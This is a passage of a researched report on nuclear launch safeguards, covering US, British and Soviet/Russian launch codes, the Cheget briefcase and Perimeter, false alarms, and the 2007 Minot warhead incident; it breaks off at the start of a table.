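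The new procedures also scheduled the weekly tests at random times. Stations could no longer ignore a real alert by assuming that a message at 9:30 on Saturday was a test, but they also lost the clue that had led most of them to the right answer in 1971. The telephone call replaced that clue. It was a better safeguard against a wrong tape because it prompted someone at the center to check what had been sent. It could not protect against a bad decision or a false warning, because the caller was at the center that had sent the message.

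After the false alert, the New York Times asked whether a similar human error could send American or Soviet weapons into action. Every Minuteman crew would authenticate the same message, so safeguards against a launch order sent by mistake with valid codes have to work before the order goes out.

Crews also have less opportunity than broadcasters to look for other evidence. Blair reported that a Minuteman crew can complete its launch checklist in a little more than a minute. He also reported that a submarine crew that received a launch order without any earlier rise in alert would surface to confirm it. Missile crews in silo fields do not pause to confirm such an order, although they could telephone other people more easily than a submerged crew could.

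### Missing cards

General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the best-known lapse with the president's card in his memoir. According to The Week's *Did Bill Clinton lose America's nuclear launch codes?*, Shelton wrote that one of Clinton's aides lost the card in 2000 and concealed the loss for months, talking his or her way around officials' regular checks. The loss came out only when the codes were due for replacement, and Clinton immediately received another card. Shelton assumed that the president had not known about the loss.

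Robert Patterson, a military aide to Clinton, told a different story in a book published seven years before Shelton's. He recalled that in 1998 he asked Clinton for the card to exchange it for a new one, and Clinton admitted that he had misplaced it. The accounts differ on the year and on who lost the card. A retired colonel who had carried the president's satchel suggested that Clinton might have lost it twice. Alternatively, Patterson or Shelton may have misremembered. Tom Ricks, a military journalist, found Shelton's account odd because it left unclear what had happened and who had known.

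There is much weaker evidence that Jimmy Carter left his card in a suit that went to the dry cleaners. ABC News repeated this old story and added that nobody would confirm or deny it.

A stranger who found the card could not have launched anything with it. Fran Townsend, a former homeland security adviser, pointed out that it is only one part of the launch protocol. The finder would also have to reach the war room and convince its officers that he was the president. The card is meant to identify the president and does not open the satchel, contrary to The Week's article.

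The greater danger was to the "always" half of the system. A president without his card could not have answered the war room's challenge in the normal way, and nobody has explained publicly what the officers would have done. They might have recognized his voice, or they might have lost minutes they needed. If Shelton's account is right, the inspection also failed the way a two-person check fails when the second person takes the first one's word. An inspector who insisted on seeing the card would have discovered the loss at once.

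### The satchel review

Blair writes that the satchel a military aide carries for the president contains war plans but no communications equipment, though Knight-Boyle's later study lists both. Another aide carries a backup for the vice president, and an aide with the backup was with Mike Pence when rioters stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

That July, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review, *Evaluation of the DoD’s Notification Procedures for the Presidential Emergency Satchel* (2021), to determine whether the Defense Department could adequately alert its officials if the satchel were lost, stolen or compromised, and whether it had adequate procedures for responding.

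The government released the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD Processes and Procedures to Alert DoD Officials* (2022) in May 2024, with most of the text blacked out. The legible parts do not mention January 6. In them, the Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had sufficient procedures for alerting officials and had followed them. The Pentagon's command center held regular exercises, and the Joint Staff kept monthly records of whether its test calls to emergency conferences had connected, but the connection rates are secret.

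This is evidence that the procedures work, but it does not show that the right people would answer. Blair had written four years earlier that in exercises and real incidents, including North Korean missile launches, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes, he wrote, none of them joined the conference, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Both accounts could be accurate, since a connection can work while the person at the other end is unavailable, and the Pentagon may have improved in the meantime.

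The DoD Inspector General also concluded that nobody could use compromised satchel materials to launch nuclear weapons, and that procedures ensured only the president could authorize their use. The reasons are redacted. The first conclusion fits Blair's account, in which a thief would have plans and perhaps a card but none of the codes that the crews check. The second is harder to judge, because Blair worried that command centers hold everything needed to send a valid order, regardless of who has the authority to give it. The report also cites a memorandum in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs assured the Speaker of the House that there was "no chance" of an illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch. A review of procedures for a lost satchel could not support a claim that absolute.

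## Missile submarines before and after outside codes

Until October 1997, American missile submarines went to sea with everything their crews needed to launch. The officers had to check a launch order against sealed authenticators, as Minuteman crews did, but no coded lock would have stopped a crew from firing without an order. British missile submarines still have no such lock.

### Why the Navy went without locks

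The usual explanation for leaving missile submarines without outside codes is that submerged boats are hard to reach. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submarine at depth can receive only short, slow messages at very low frequencies. If its missiles needed a code from shore and an attack had destroyed the headquarters that held it, the crew could not launch them. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1988) warned that accurate Soviet weapons could hit communications facilities "without which the submarines are rendered ineffective."

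This argument against locks is weaker than it looks. According to the same article, nobody could use a nuclear weapon without an emergency action message from the president or a successor, so a submarine that had heard nothing was not supposed to fire anyway. A code sent inside the order needs no extra link, as Wiesner had argued about the weapons in Europe. A lock prevents an ordered launch only when the order arrives without a usable code, for instance because the message is garbled or the surviving commander does not have the codes.

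Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain who managed a weapons surety program, recalled in an article for the Naval Submarine League that the submarine force had argued successfully for years that a lock would be redundant. The force argued that a launch was so complex, and needed so many people, that two officers could not start a war on their own.

The Navy also had a reason not to complain about its communications. Around 1988, as Washington and Moscow negotiated cuts in long-range weapons, John Weinstein of the Navy Department wrote another article for the Naval Submarine League to protect the submarines' share of the arsenal. He called it a myth that their communication links were few and fragile. Relay aircraft were always airborne over both oceans, he wrote, and an agency outside the Navy had found nearly unbroken contact with alert submarines over two decades. The Navy could hardly make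 this case and also tell the same officials that a code might never arrive. However, Weinstein's evidence came from peacetime patrols, so it cannot show how the links would perform after an attack.

### Consent on board before 1997

A launch order told the crew which forces and targets were involved and when to strike, and it carried an authentication value. A two-person team held the sealed copy that this value had to match. The captain and the executive officer, the second in command, also checked the order independently. According to Lyman, the message also had to make sense in the context in which it arrived. This gave the officers some room to doubt an order that passed every formal test.

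The captain then announced over the ship's loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed, and the executive officer made a similar announcement over a separate telephone system. The weapons crew could act only after hearing both. Exercises and test launches used different words, so the crew never heard the real announcement in a drill.

The Navy also divided up the keys. According to a 1986 memorandum that Weinstein summarized:

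- a two-person team held the keys to the fire control system, which prepares the missiles and gives them their targets;
- only the captain had access to the keys to the launcher system;
- the weapons officer controlled the firing key.

The captain could stop the launch at any point. When PBS NewsHour reporters watched a drill aboard the USS Pennsylvania, the weapons officer held the trigger, a black device that looked like a joystick.

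Minuteman officers turn their keys together, and each can see what the other is doing. On a submarine, people in different compartments carry out different parts of a launch. A captain who wanted to fire without an order needed the weapons officer, who held the trigger, and the weapons officer could not prepare the missiles alone.

### The safe that the crew cannot open

In 1992, after initiatives by Senator Sam Nunn and President George H. W. Bush, a commission chaired by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed the safeguards on all American nuclear weapons. It recommended locking a critical component of the submarines' launch system in a safe on board and sending the combination only with a launch order. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told the services to comply. The Clinton administration's review of nuclear policy then recommended coded control devices on every nuclear system,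 "including submarines", by 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release, September 22, 1994* (1994). President Clinton issued the requirement as a presidential directive.

The engineers had to design a device that would not delay a launch, lengthen the launch order or make the missiles less reliable. It had to let crews test the system at sea, fire test missiles while carrying nuclear-armed ones, and jettison a damaged missile in an emergency. Because Britain had bought the same Trident weapon system, the device also could not alter equipment that the two navies shared.

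Their solution was to lock one of the captain's keys in a new safe. The key had been kept with the sealed authenticators in a safe that two people on board could open together. A team on shore sets the new safe's combination, working in two groups that each know only half of it. When an order arrives, the crew works out the combination from an unlock value in the message while other officers continue preparing the missiles. The Navy installed the safes in the summer of 1997 and put the system into force on October 1.

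The new safe has two locks with the same combination, and opening either one is enough. If each lock had a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance of jamming, both would jam about once in a million attempts. This is the reverse of the Minuteman arrangement, which needs two votes, because the engineers were guarding against a failure to launch. The second lock would not help if the shore team had set the wrong combination, since neither lock would open with the right one.

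Lyman insisted that the system was not a permissive action link, because it locks one key and does not change the warheads or launchers. He also denied that it was meant to restrain a rogue crew, writing that the commission had considered that danger and found the argument fallacious. The commission had instead judged that the end of the Cold War made a slightly slower or less certain response acceptable, and that a second code would give the captain more confidence in an order. Separate organizations create and deliver the authenticators and the unlock values, and the two come together only at the top levels of command.

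Whatever the motive, the safe's main effect was to withhold something the crew needs to launch. Before 1997, the procedures imposed delay and required several people's judgment and proof of who had given the order, but the crew already had everything they needed to fire the missiles. Now they also need a combination sent from shore. This second code strengthened the proof of origin too, since a forger would need both codes. The designers tried to avoid adding delay, and the safe adds no new judgment, because the people who send the combination have already decided to launch.

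A safe is a weaker barrier than a lock inside a warhead, and a whole crew that wanted to break into the safe would have weeks at sea to try.

### Britain's sealed letters

Britain has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea since 1969. For decades its government said little about how a launch would work. In 1995 Lord Kennet asked whether the Trident missiles in British submarines would have coded control devices like the American ones, and the minister replied that the government did not comment in detail (Hansard, 1995).

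The fullest public account of British launch procedure comes from Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was the Ministry of Defence's senior official for nuclear command and control. In *United Kingdom*, he wrote that only the prime minister, or a deputy named in advance if the prime minister is dead, can authorize a launch. After the prime minister issues the order, two operators handle it at every stage. On the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, authenticate the order and decode it with two separate sets of cryptography. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a different rule, under which the prime minister and a senior deputy must both transmit the request. Gower's version is more likely to be right, because he worked on the system and the government also says that only the prime minister can authorize a launch. SIPRI's version may have come from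 the use of paired operators.

British missile submarines have no coded locks of any kind because, as Gower explained, Britain is small enough that one overwhelming attack could kill the prime minister and the deputies and destroy the means of sending an order. Each prime minister therefore writes a letter to the captains of the four submarines, with instructions to follow if that happens. An enemy cannot rule out that the letter orders retaliation, whatever it actually contains. An outside code would defeat this plan, because nobody would be left to send it. Keeping the code in the safe with the letter would add little control, since the crew would already have it, as Minuteman crews did before 1977.

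Writing the letters was one of Andy Burnham's first duties when he became prime minister in July 2026. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) describes how senior officers bring the prime minister several drafts, which he can use or ignore, and a shredder for whatever he discards. He writes four identical letters by hand, which go into what one former captain called a safe within a safe. His predecessor's letters are destroyed unopened. Scholars think a letter can order retaliation, forbid it, place the submarine under an allied command such as the American or Canadian one, or leave the decision to the captain.

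The captain may open the letter only after a long series of checks has convinced him that the country has been devastated. One check is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Forces News repeats a report that submarines briefly went on nuclear alert in 2004, when a power cut took the station off the air for 15 minutes. Like the Minuteman timer that lets a single vote stand, the procedure relies on silence, which can have ordinary causes. But the British checks take much longer and include more than the radio.

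### The ministry's case and the bicycle key

In November 2007 the BBC reported that British submarine captains could in theory launch their missiles without a code from the prime minister's office. Britain's older nuclear bombs, withdrawn in 1998, had an even simpler safeguard. According to UK Defence Journal, they used the kind of key that opens a bicycle lock. Such a key would hinder a thief who had only the bomb, but it could not stop a squadron whose officers held the key from using the bomb without authorization.

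In AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007), the ministry called coded safeguards "not relevant" to Trident because a launch needed a coordinated effort by key individuals from a crew of 150, who would first have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order. The US Navy had used the same argument until 1992. The letters offer a much better justification, but the ministry did not mention them, possibly because they were still secret. According to Gower, every part of the current arrangements was secret until the government cooperated with a BBC program in December 2008.

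Britain chose to do without a code because it wanted to be able to retaliate after its government had been destroyed. The equipment it shared with the United States did not force this choice. The Americans had designed their safe to leave the shared parts of Trident unchanged, so a British version would presumably have been possible.

Nothing published in 2025 or 2026 points to a change. *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a government guide issued in August 2026, repeats that only the prime minister can authorize the use of British nuclear weapons. It mentions no coded device on the current Vanguard submarines or on the Dreadnought class that will replace them in the 2030s. It confirms that the RAF's new F-35A jets could carry American bombs, which would stay under American control.

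### What a large crew can prevent

A submarine's crew is a real safeguard against a captain who decides to fire on his own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch needs 15 people and that each would independently go along with an obviously unauthorized launch half the time. All 15 would then cooperate about once in 33,000 attempts. Sailors under one captain do not decide independently, but one refusal at a critical post is enough to stop the launch, and it may encourage others to refuse.

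If the 15 believe a genuine order has arrived and each does his job 99 percent of the time, all 15 cooperate 86 percent of the time, which is what the "always" requirement demands. The protection therefore depends on what the crew believe, and most of them never see the message. On an American submarine before 1997, the two-person team, the captain and the executive officer checked it, and everyone else relied on their word. On a British submarine, two officers authenticate the order and the captain must confirm that it passed, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Submarines* (2020). The ministry describes the safeguard as a crew of 150, but only about three people judge whether the order is real. If those few conspired or made the same mistake, the rest could help carry out the launch in good faith.

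The American safe closes much of that gap. Four conspirators could still announce a false order, but they would not have the combination needed to open it. The safe also stops a forger who has obtained only the authenticators. It would not stop an order that the top command sends by mistake, because that message would contain both codes.

The crew's condition also matters more than its size. A Vanguard-class submarine now carries 135 people and a Dreadnought-class submarine will carry 130, but the strain on crews has grown. HMS Vengeance spent a record seven months on patrol because refits of her sister ships had overrun, according to Antena 3's *Rezerviștii britanici au primit o scrisoare de la Ministerul Apărării*. Without an outside code, preventing an unauthorised launch depends more on the crew's alertness and readiness to object.

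Officers might catch a mistaken order by checking for signs of an attack. Robert Forsyth, a former second in command of a submarine with Polaris missiles, Trident's predecessor, wrote in a comment on Gower's article that he and his captain had agreed not to fire without positive indications that Britain was under attack. Gower replied that this was insubordination and had left a "gaping hole" in British and NATO security. In a later comment, Forsyth wrote that if the BBC had sounded normal, the two men would have paused before firing and might have broken radio silence to call home. He insisted that they had been prepared to fire in the circumstances described in their pre-patrol briefing, and argued that a captain who turns his key can be legally responsible for what follows.

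The pause could have stopped a launch based on an authentic but mistaken order, which none of the codes could do. But it could also have obstructed a lawful order to use the weapons first. NATO policy kept that option open, and the government had not given two officers the power to rule it out. Gower would put the delay in London, before the order is sent. He wrote that a cancellation might not reach the submarine in time, so officials would advise a prime minister with any doubt to withhold the firing message until the last safe moment.

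## Soviet and Russian blocking codes and the Cheget briefcase

British missile submarines carry everything a launch requires, because an attack might leave nobody alive to send a code. Soviet planners feared the same kind of attack, but in peacetime their missiles could not carry out a launch order until the leadership in Moscow gave permission. If the leaders died after giving it, a backup command post could send the order for them.

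Much of what outsiders know about Soviet and Russian blocking codes and the Cheget comes from three people. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet missile officer, published a book on nuclear command in 2003. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, covered the Soviet system in a 1993 book. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, relies on Yarynich for much of the procedure and differs from both men on some points. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) writes that documents on Soviet accidents hardly exist and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

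### Warheads in separate hands

The earliest Soviet bombs were sets of components that specialized crews had to assemble. For about a decade the nuclear industry, not the armed forces, stored, assembled and delivered the weapons. Podvig infers that releasing a weapon took a joint decision by political and military leaders. In 1958 the job passed to a new body, the 12th Main Directorate of the Ministry of Defense, which still has it.

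The first Soviet ballistic missiles stood on duty without warheads, so a regiment that mutinied would have had no armed missiles to fire. If ordered, the directorate's personnel would have taken the warheads out of storage, moved them to a set point and fitted them to the missiles, or loaded bombs onto aircraft. Podvig found no sign that Soviet bombers ever patrolled with nuclear weapons on board.

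The United States had rejected separate storage for Thor as too slow. The Soviet Union could accept the delay because its planners expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis, which would give them time to prepare.

Separation never fully applied at sea, where crews took custody of nuclear torpedoes and of early cruise and ballistic missiles once the weapons were aboard. On land, it ended for long-range missiles in the second half of the 1960s, when the Soviet Union began putting them in silos. The directorate's units installed the warhead and then handed the armed missile to its crew. Shorter-range weapons stayed in storage, and Podvig thinks this separation partly explains why no accounts of accidents with them have surfaced.

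### Sealed codes and blocking devices

At first, launch orders traveled over ordinary military cable and radio networks. Each order included authorization codes, which the receiving unit checked against codes that the General Staff, the armed forces' central command, had distributed in advance. Like the American sealed authenticators, these codes could not stop a crew from acting without an order.

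Podvig writes that blocking devices, the Soviet counterpart of the American coded locks, arrived "much later" than the sealed codes, but gives no year. The need for them must have grown once crews had custody of armed missiles, since separate storage no longer prevented an unauthorized launch.

In the late 1960s a government commission recommended a strategy of "deep second strike", in which the Soviet Union would absorb an attack and then retaliate. This required hardened silos and a command system that could still deliver orders after nuclear explosions. Its designers studied how many people should take part in the decision. They also set a target for safety, which Gennady Khromov described to Podvig in a 2002 interview: an unauthorized launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. If that means an object a kilometer across, which hits the Earth roughly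 once in 500,000 years, the chance over 40 years of service would be about

40 ÷ 500,000 = 1 in 12,500.

No test could confirm such a figure. It also covers only unauthorized launches, so it excludes a launch that leaders ordered because of a false warning.

A malfunction showed that by the mid-1970s the command system could generate orders automatically. According to Yarynich's book, the system sent the missile forces' command centers a combat alert order that nobody had given. Of about 30 centers, one put its division on alert, and the rest recognized the order as an error. The risk, as with the American broadcasters in 1971, is that people who dismiss a false order might also dismiss a real one.

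### Three briefcases and the network behind them

The Cheget is a portable terminal in a briefcase that travels with the Russian president. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) quotes Yarynich as saying that its purpose is "to prepare and issue authorization for the use of nuclear weapons." It connects to Kavkaz, a communications network through which senior officials confer while they decide. Kavkaz connects to Kazbek, the wider system that links everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces.

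Writers usually say only that the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff are believed to have the other two terminals, but the evidence for 1991 is firmer. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who commanded the General Staff division that ran the equipment, told prosecutors that the system assigned terminals to the president, the minister and the chief, and connected them through the central command post. Russian Life (2025) lists the same three holders today. The officers who carry the briefcase are colonels and navy captains from a unit called Service "K", a name that probably comes from Kazbek.

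A warning of attack passes through several headquarters before it reaches a briefcase. The command posts for the satellites and radars report to the headquarters of the early-warning forces, which adds its own assessment and passes the alarm to the air defense command. That command informs the General Staff. The alarm indicates whether the system has detected a single target, a group or a massive launch. If the General Staff considers it valid, the duty officer sets up a conference call over Kavkaz. Some alarms may go up the chain automatically, with assessments sent later.

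Two false alarms tested the early part of this chain. On January 13, 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how it worked, without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command center, including the General Staff. The early-warning headquarters called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system treated an American missile track that it used for calibration as real. Neither alarm triggered the retaliation procedure.

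The General Staff ran the forces from one central command post for fifty years. In December 2014 a new National Defense Command and Control Center took over, with a separate center for the strategic nuclear forces, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020).

### A permission and then an order

Pressing a button on the Cheget does not fire a missile. In Podvig's reconstruction, the path to a launch has the following steps.

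| Step | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher readiness | The General Staff, probably on its own authority | Forces and command centers prepare, but the system still cannot carry a launch order |
| Preliminary command | The national leadership, through the Cheget terminals | The communication channels can now carry a launch order to the forces |
| Launch order | The leadership, after confirmation of an attack, or a reserve command post under set conditions | The forces can fire |

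Podvig and Yarynich use "preliminary command" for different steps. Podvig uses it for a combination of two steps that Yarynich called the "permission" and the "direct command", while Yarynich used it for the order to raise readiness. Readers who apply Podvig's definition to Yarynich's account of the mid-1970s malfunction would conclude that the system had mistakenly opened the way to a launch, when it had only sent out an alert.

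Podvig thinks leaders would not hesitate long over the preliminary command, because it launches nothing. The General Staff would then wait for proof of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could still decide not to respond, for example if they took a single explosion for an accident.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, which covers the late 1990s, describes two ways the General Staff could carry out a launch order from the leaders. It could send its unlock and launch codes to the commanders of individual weapons, whose crews would then launch them. Crews of submarines in dock could fire within 9 to 15 minutes of receiving the order. Alternatively, command centers near Moscow and elsewhere could launch land-based missiles remotely, without the help of the missile crews or their immediate superiors.

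The two accounts disagree about how long the leaders would wait before launching. The Federation of American Scientists, which lists testimony by Blair among its sources, says the Soviet system relied on launch on warning, meaning a launch while the enemy's missiles are still in flight. It puts the time for obtaining permission at ten minutes. Podvig says the Soviet Union considered this posture in the late 1960s and rejected it. Its early-warning radars were on its own territory and would have detected incoming missiles too late, and satellites could confirm an attack but would not add much time. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved toward launching while under attack, which still required detecting explosions.

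Podvig's case is stronger for the Soviet period because it explains why the system had a separate permission. Leaders who meant to fire on the first alarm would have had little use for a step that only opens the channels. Waiting out an attack also made sense to planners who needed few surviving weapons. One Soviet document suggests that they expected only about 15 percent of their mobile missile launchers to survive, and considered these enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. But Podvig concedes that the equipment allowed launch on warning, so the disagreement is about how leaders intended to use it.

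### Gorbachev's terminal, August 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, was on vacation at Foros in Crimea when members of his government tried to overthrow him. The plotters' prosecutors later published the testimony of the officers who looked after his Cheget briefcase, and Tsypkin, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, translated it.

Nine General Staff officers had accompanied Gorbachev, and three at a time stood a 24-hour watch in a guesthouse about 100 meters from his home. At 16:32 on August 18 their equipment signaled that all its links had gone down. The officers could reach only a nearby government exchange by radio telephone, where they were told there had been a breakdown. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, then told the watch commander, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, that the communications were supposed to be off, that this would last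 24 hours and that the president knew. When Kirillov questioned the general in charge of the leaders' bodyguards, the general told him it was none of his business. The direct line to Gorbachev was also dead.

Moscow learned of the break soon after 17:00, but Boldyrev got no explanation until 7:45 the next morning, when a duty officer blamed a rock slide near Foros. By then Boldyrev had heard on the radio that a committee had taken power, and he realized the rock slide story was false. The General Staff ordered him to bring the terminal back to Moscow, but he could not telephone his own officers until the deputy chairman of the KGB, the security police, gave permission. The watch left Foros by 14:00 and flew out that evening in the president's plane. They had made the terminal useless by erasing its memory.

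Two of the plot's supporters, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, still had briefcases, but operators in Moscow deactivated both once Gorbachev's had gone. According to Blair, the rules of succession would have activated a backup terminal for the vice president, Gennady Yanaev, whom the plotters had put forward as the new leader. Tsypkin found no evidence that Yanaev received one, and Yarynich reported that the military denied him access to Kazbek. The commanders of the missile forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would succeed and reportedly agreed to keep the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces.

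It is less clear whether the Soviet Union could still have launched its missiles. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission in charge of the Soviet defense industry, stated that the General Staff could order a retaliatory strike without the president. Blair reached a similar conclusion, and the Federation of American Scientists adds that the General Staff has direct access to the codes. These claims are consistent if Boldyrev meant the normal procedure and Maslyukov an emergency one. Tsypkin's sources mention a manual mode of the command system, which supports this reading. In that case, the three terminals kept a faction of politicians from seizing the arsenal, but the "never" requirement ultimately depended on the few generals who held the codes.

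Tsypkin blames politics for the lapse and rates the technical barriers highly. The KGB controlled the president's telephone lines, and officers who answered only to the president let KGB generals take his terminal out of service. Later changes dealt with this weakness. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of Russia, broke up the KGB. Vladimir Putin returned several of its parts to its main successor, but kept the leaders' bodyguards, communications and bunkers in separate agencies under his own control. As of 2004, Tsypkin knew of no change to the nuclear command system itself.

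### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew toward the North Pole, reached a height of about 1,500 kilometers, and passed through the view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Norway had sent notice, but the radar operators had probably not received it. The rocket was also much larger than any launched from the site before.

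In the Federation of American Scientists' account, the duty general feared that even a lone missile might be meant to disrupt Russia's command system ahead of a larger attack. He alerted the leadership, and all three briefcases sounded an alarm. Yeltsin, his defense minister and the chief of the General Staff conferred and followed the rocket on their terminals, while a signal raised the readiness of the strategic forces. The Russians realized their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. If this account is right, it was the first time a leader used the briefcase in an alert.

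Podvig doubts that anyone used the briefcase. He accepts that the radar detected the rocket and that word of it reached a command center in Moscow. The claim came from Yeltsin, who announced the next day that he had used the briefcase. No informed person without a stake in the story confirmed this, even at a workshop that brought participants together twenty years later. Podvig also cites a 2014 message from Blair as evidence that somebody demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Early on, the news agency Interfax wrongly reported that Russian defenses had intercepted the missile, though Russia had no such defenses in the area, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

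Yeltsin had a reason to embellish, because the briefcase had become a symbol of who ruled Russia. When he had heart surgery in 1996, his staff made a public show of him taking it back from the prime minister as soon as he woke up. On balance, the evidence is against the conference having taken place. Even if it did, the leaders could only have issued the preliminary command at that stage, and nobody has reported that they did. Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident.

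The condition of the Russian system at the time was more worrying. In January 1997 Defense Minister Igor Rodionov wrote to Yeltsin that nobody could guarantee the reliability of the control systems. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the central system sometimes dropped into a neutral state in which it could not send commands. In a few cases individual silos or regiments reported that they were in "combat mode", though the main system could prevent any accidental launch. Russian officials denied that control was weakening. Failing into the neutral state is safer, but it leaves the country temporarily unable to send the launch orders on which deterrence depends.

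### Perimeter

If a country waits for explosions before retaliating, an enemy has reason to aim its first strikes at the leadership. The Soviet Union built a backup communication system called Perimeter to address this risk. Perimeter uses command missiles, which carry a transmitter in place of a warhead. In flight, these missiles send the launch order directly to individual silos, bypassing all intermediate headquarters.

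The people who would send it sit in a reserve command post. According to Podvig, who follows Yarynich here, they could act only if:

- the leadership had already issued the preliminary command;
- sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions;
- the post had lost contact with both the leaders and the General Staff's central command post.

It is unknown how much freedom the crew then has. Many writers assume the crew has no role. The Moscow Times (2020) cites reports that Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, would trigger missile launches automatically. RAND describes it as an automated system that permits a launch "without oversight or real-time commands from national leadership." The argument reached a wide public in October 1993, when the New York Times published an article by Blair about Russia's "doomsday machine". Yarynich replied in the same newspaper, under a headline that referred to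 the machine's "safety catch".

Podvig's evidence favors Yarynich. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss an automatic mode that the leaders would have switched on in a period of threat and disclosed to the adversary, presumably to discourage an attack on Moscow. But they also show that the idea lacked support at the top and that the command system never operated this way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation. RAND's wording is accurate in that the crew could act without a fresh order from leaders who might be dead, but it wrongly omits the crew and the permission the leaders would have given beforehand.

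The argument for Perimeter is that it takes pressure off the leaders, because a president who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning. However, one of its conditions is silence, which is no more conclusive than in the British radio check. The plotters at Foros cut off a president's communications in a minute with no weapon involved. Detecting explosions is a much stronger condition, though a fault affecting both the sensors and the communication links could meet both conditions.

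The low threshold for the preliminary command also creates a risk that Podvig does not discuss. If leaders issue the command during a false alarm, they launch no missiles but meet the first of the three conditions for a launch by the reserve post. Until someone withdraws the permission, the country's safety depends on the other two conditions and the crew's judgment.

Russia appears to have kept Perimeter. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* reproduces an Interfax report on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the missile forces' main staff, under a headline stating that Perimeter had been modernized. In November 2020 Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today." Neither statement addresses how automatic Perimeter is. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation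 with two former American officials, claims that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not, which bears on proposals for an automatic American response. The Soviet record supports the need for a channel that survives an attack, but it does not show that the decision itself must be automatic, because Soviet leaders had that option and turned it down.

### The doctrine of 2024

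Russian law makes the president supreme commander of the armed forces. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Russia's military doctrine says that "the decision to use nuclear weapons shall be taken by the President". The nuclear doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 keeps that rule and does not mention any need for several officials to agree. Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet system required such agreement, and the General Secretary of the Communist Party very probably could not order a launch alone. Russia has not made public whether the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff must still take part or only advise.

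The 2024 text made larger changes to the circumstances in which the president may decide to use nuclear weapons. The 2020 version already listed "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies. The 2024 version added reliable data on a massive launch of "air and space attack means", which include aircraft and cruise missiles, and it does not require the attack to be nuclear. Both provisions allow for a launch on warning, before any weapon has exploded.

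Podvig thinks this is partly meant to keep adversaries guessing. The geography that made the Soviet Union prefer to wait has not changed, and he expects the basic procedure has not either. If Russia did adopt launch on warning, though, a separate permission would give less protection. The leaders might send the permission and the launch order within minutes of each other, based on the same radar data, and false alarms would become much more dangerous.

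### Where each country keeps its codes

In both the United States and Russia, the military, not the president, holds the codes that unlock nuclear weapons, contrary to the popular image of the briefcase. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the General Staff keeps the Russian codes at its various command centers.

The American president's card only identifies him, while the Cheget transmits the Russian president's authorization. In its normal mode, the Russian system will not carry a launch order without that authorization. A Pentagon officer who tried to send an order without the president would be breaking the law but would have the codes at hand. A Russian officer would also have to bypass the requirement for presidential authorization. Maslyukov and Blair believed that the General Staff had a way to do this.

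Russian missile crews are less of a check on a launch than Minuteman crews are. The General Staff can launch its land-based missiles remotely at any time, whereas the American airborne system replaces Minuteman crews only as a backup. A Russian crew that doubted an order therefore could not count on stopping it by refusing to act. The remaining checks are in Moscow, among the people on the Kavkaz call and the officers who hold the codes.

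## Discipline failures in the US Air Force, 2007 to 2014

Coded locks, sealed authenticators and launch votes depend on personnel knowing where the weapons are, completing their checklists and reporting mistakes. Between 2007 and 2014, the US Air Force found several times that some of its personnel had stopped doing these things.

### Six warheads flown by mistake

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew more than 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew did not know the missiles carried nuclear warheads, and nobody noticed the warheads were missing for over 36 hours. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing published as *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the chairman, Carl Levin, said each warhead had about ten times the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb.

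The Air Force had been removing the warheads from cruise missiles at Minot and sending the missiles to Barksdale. A B-52 carried twelve at a time, on two racks of six called pylons. In its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, traces the mistake to a change of plan. Staff at Minot replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose parts would expire sooner. They changed the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents, so the crews collected the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads. A cruise missile looks the same from the outside with or without a warhead.

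Four groups in turn had to check what each missile contained, so a paperwork error alone should not have put warheads on an aircraft. The table combines the board's account with a list that Levin read out and an Air Force general accepted as accurate.

| Who | What they had to do | What they did |
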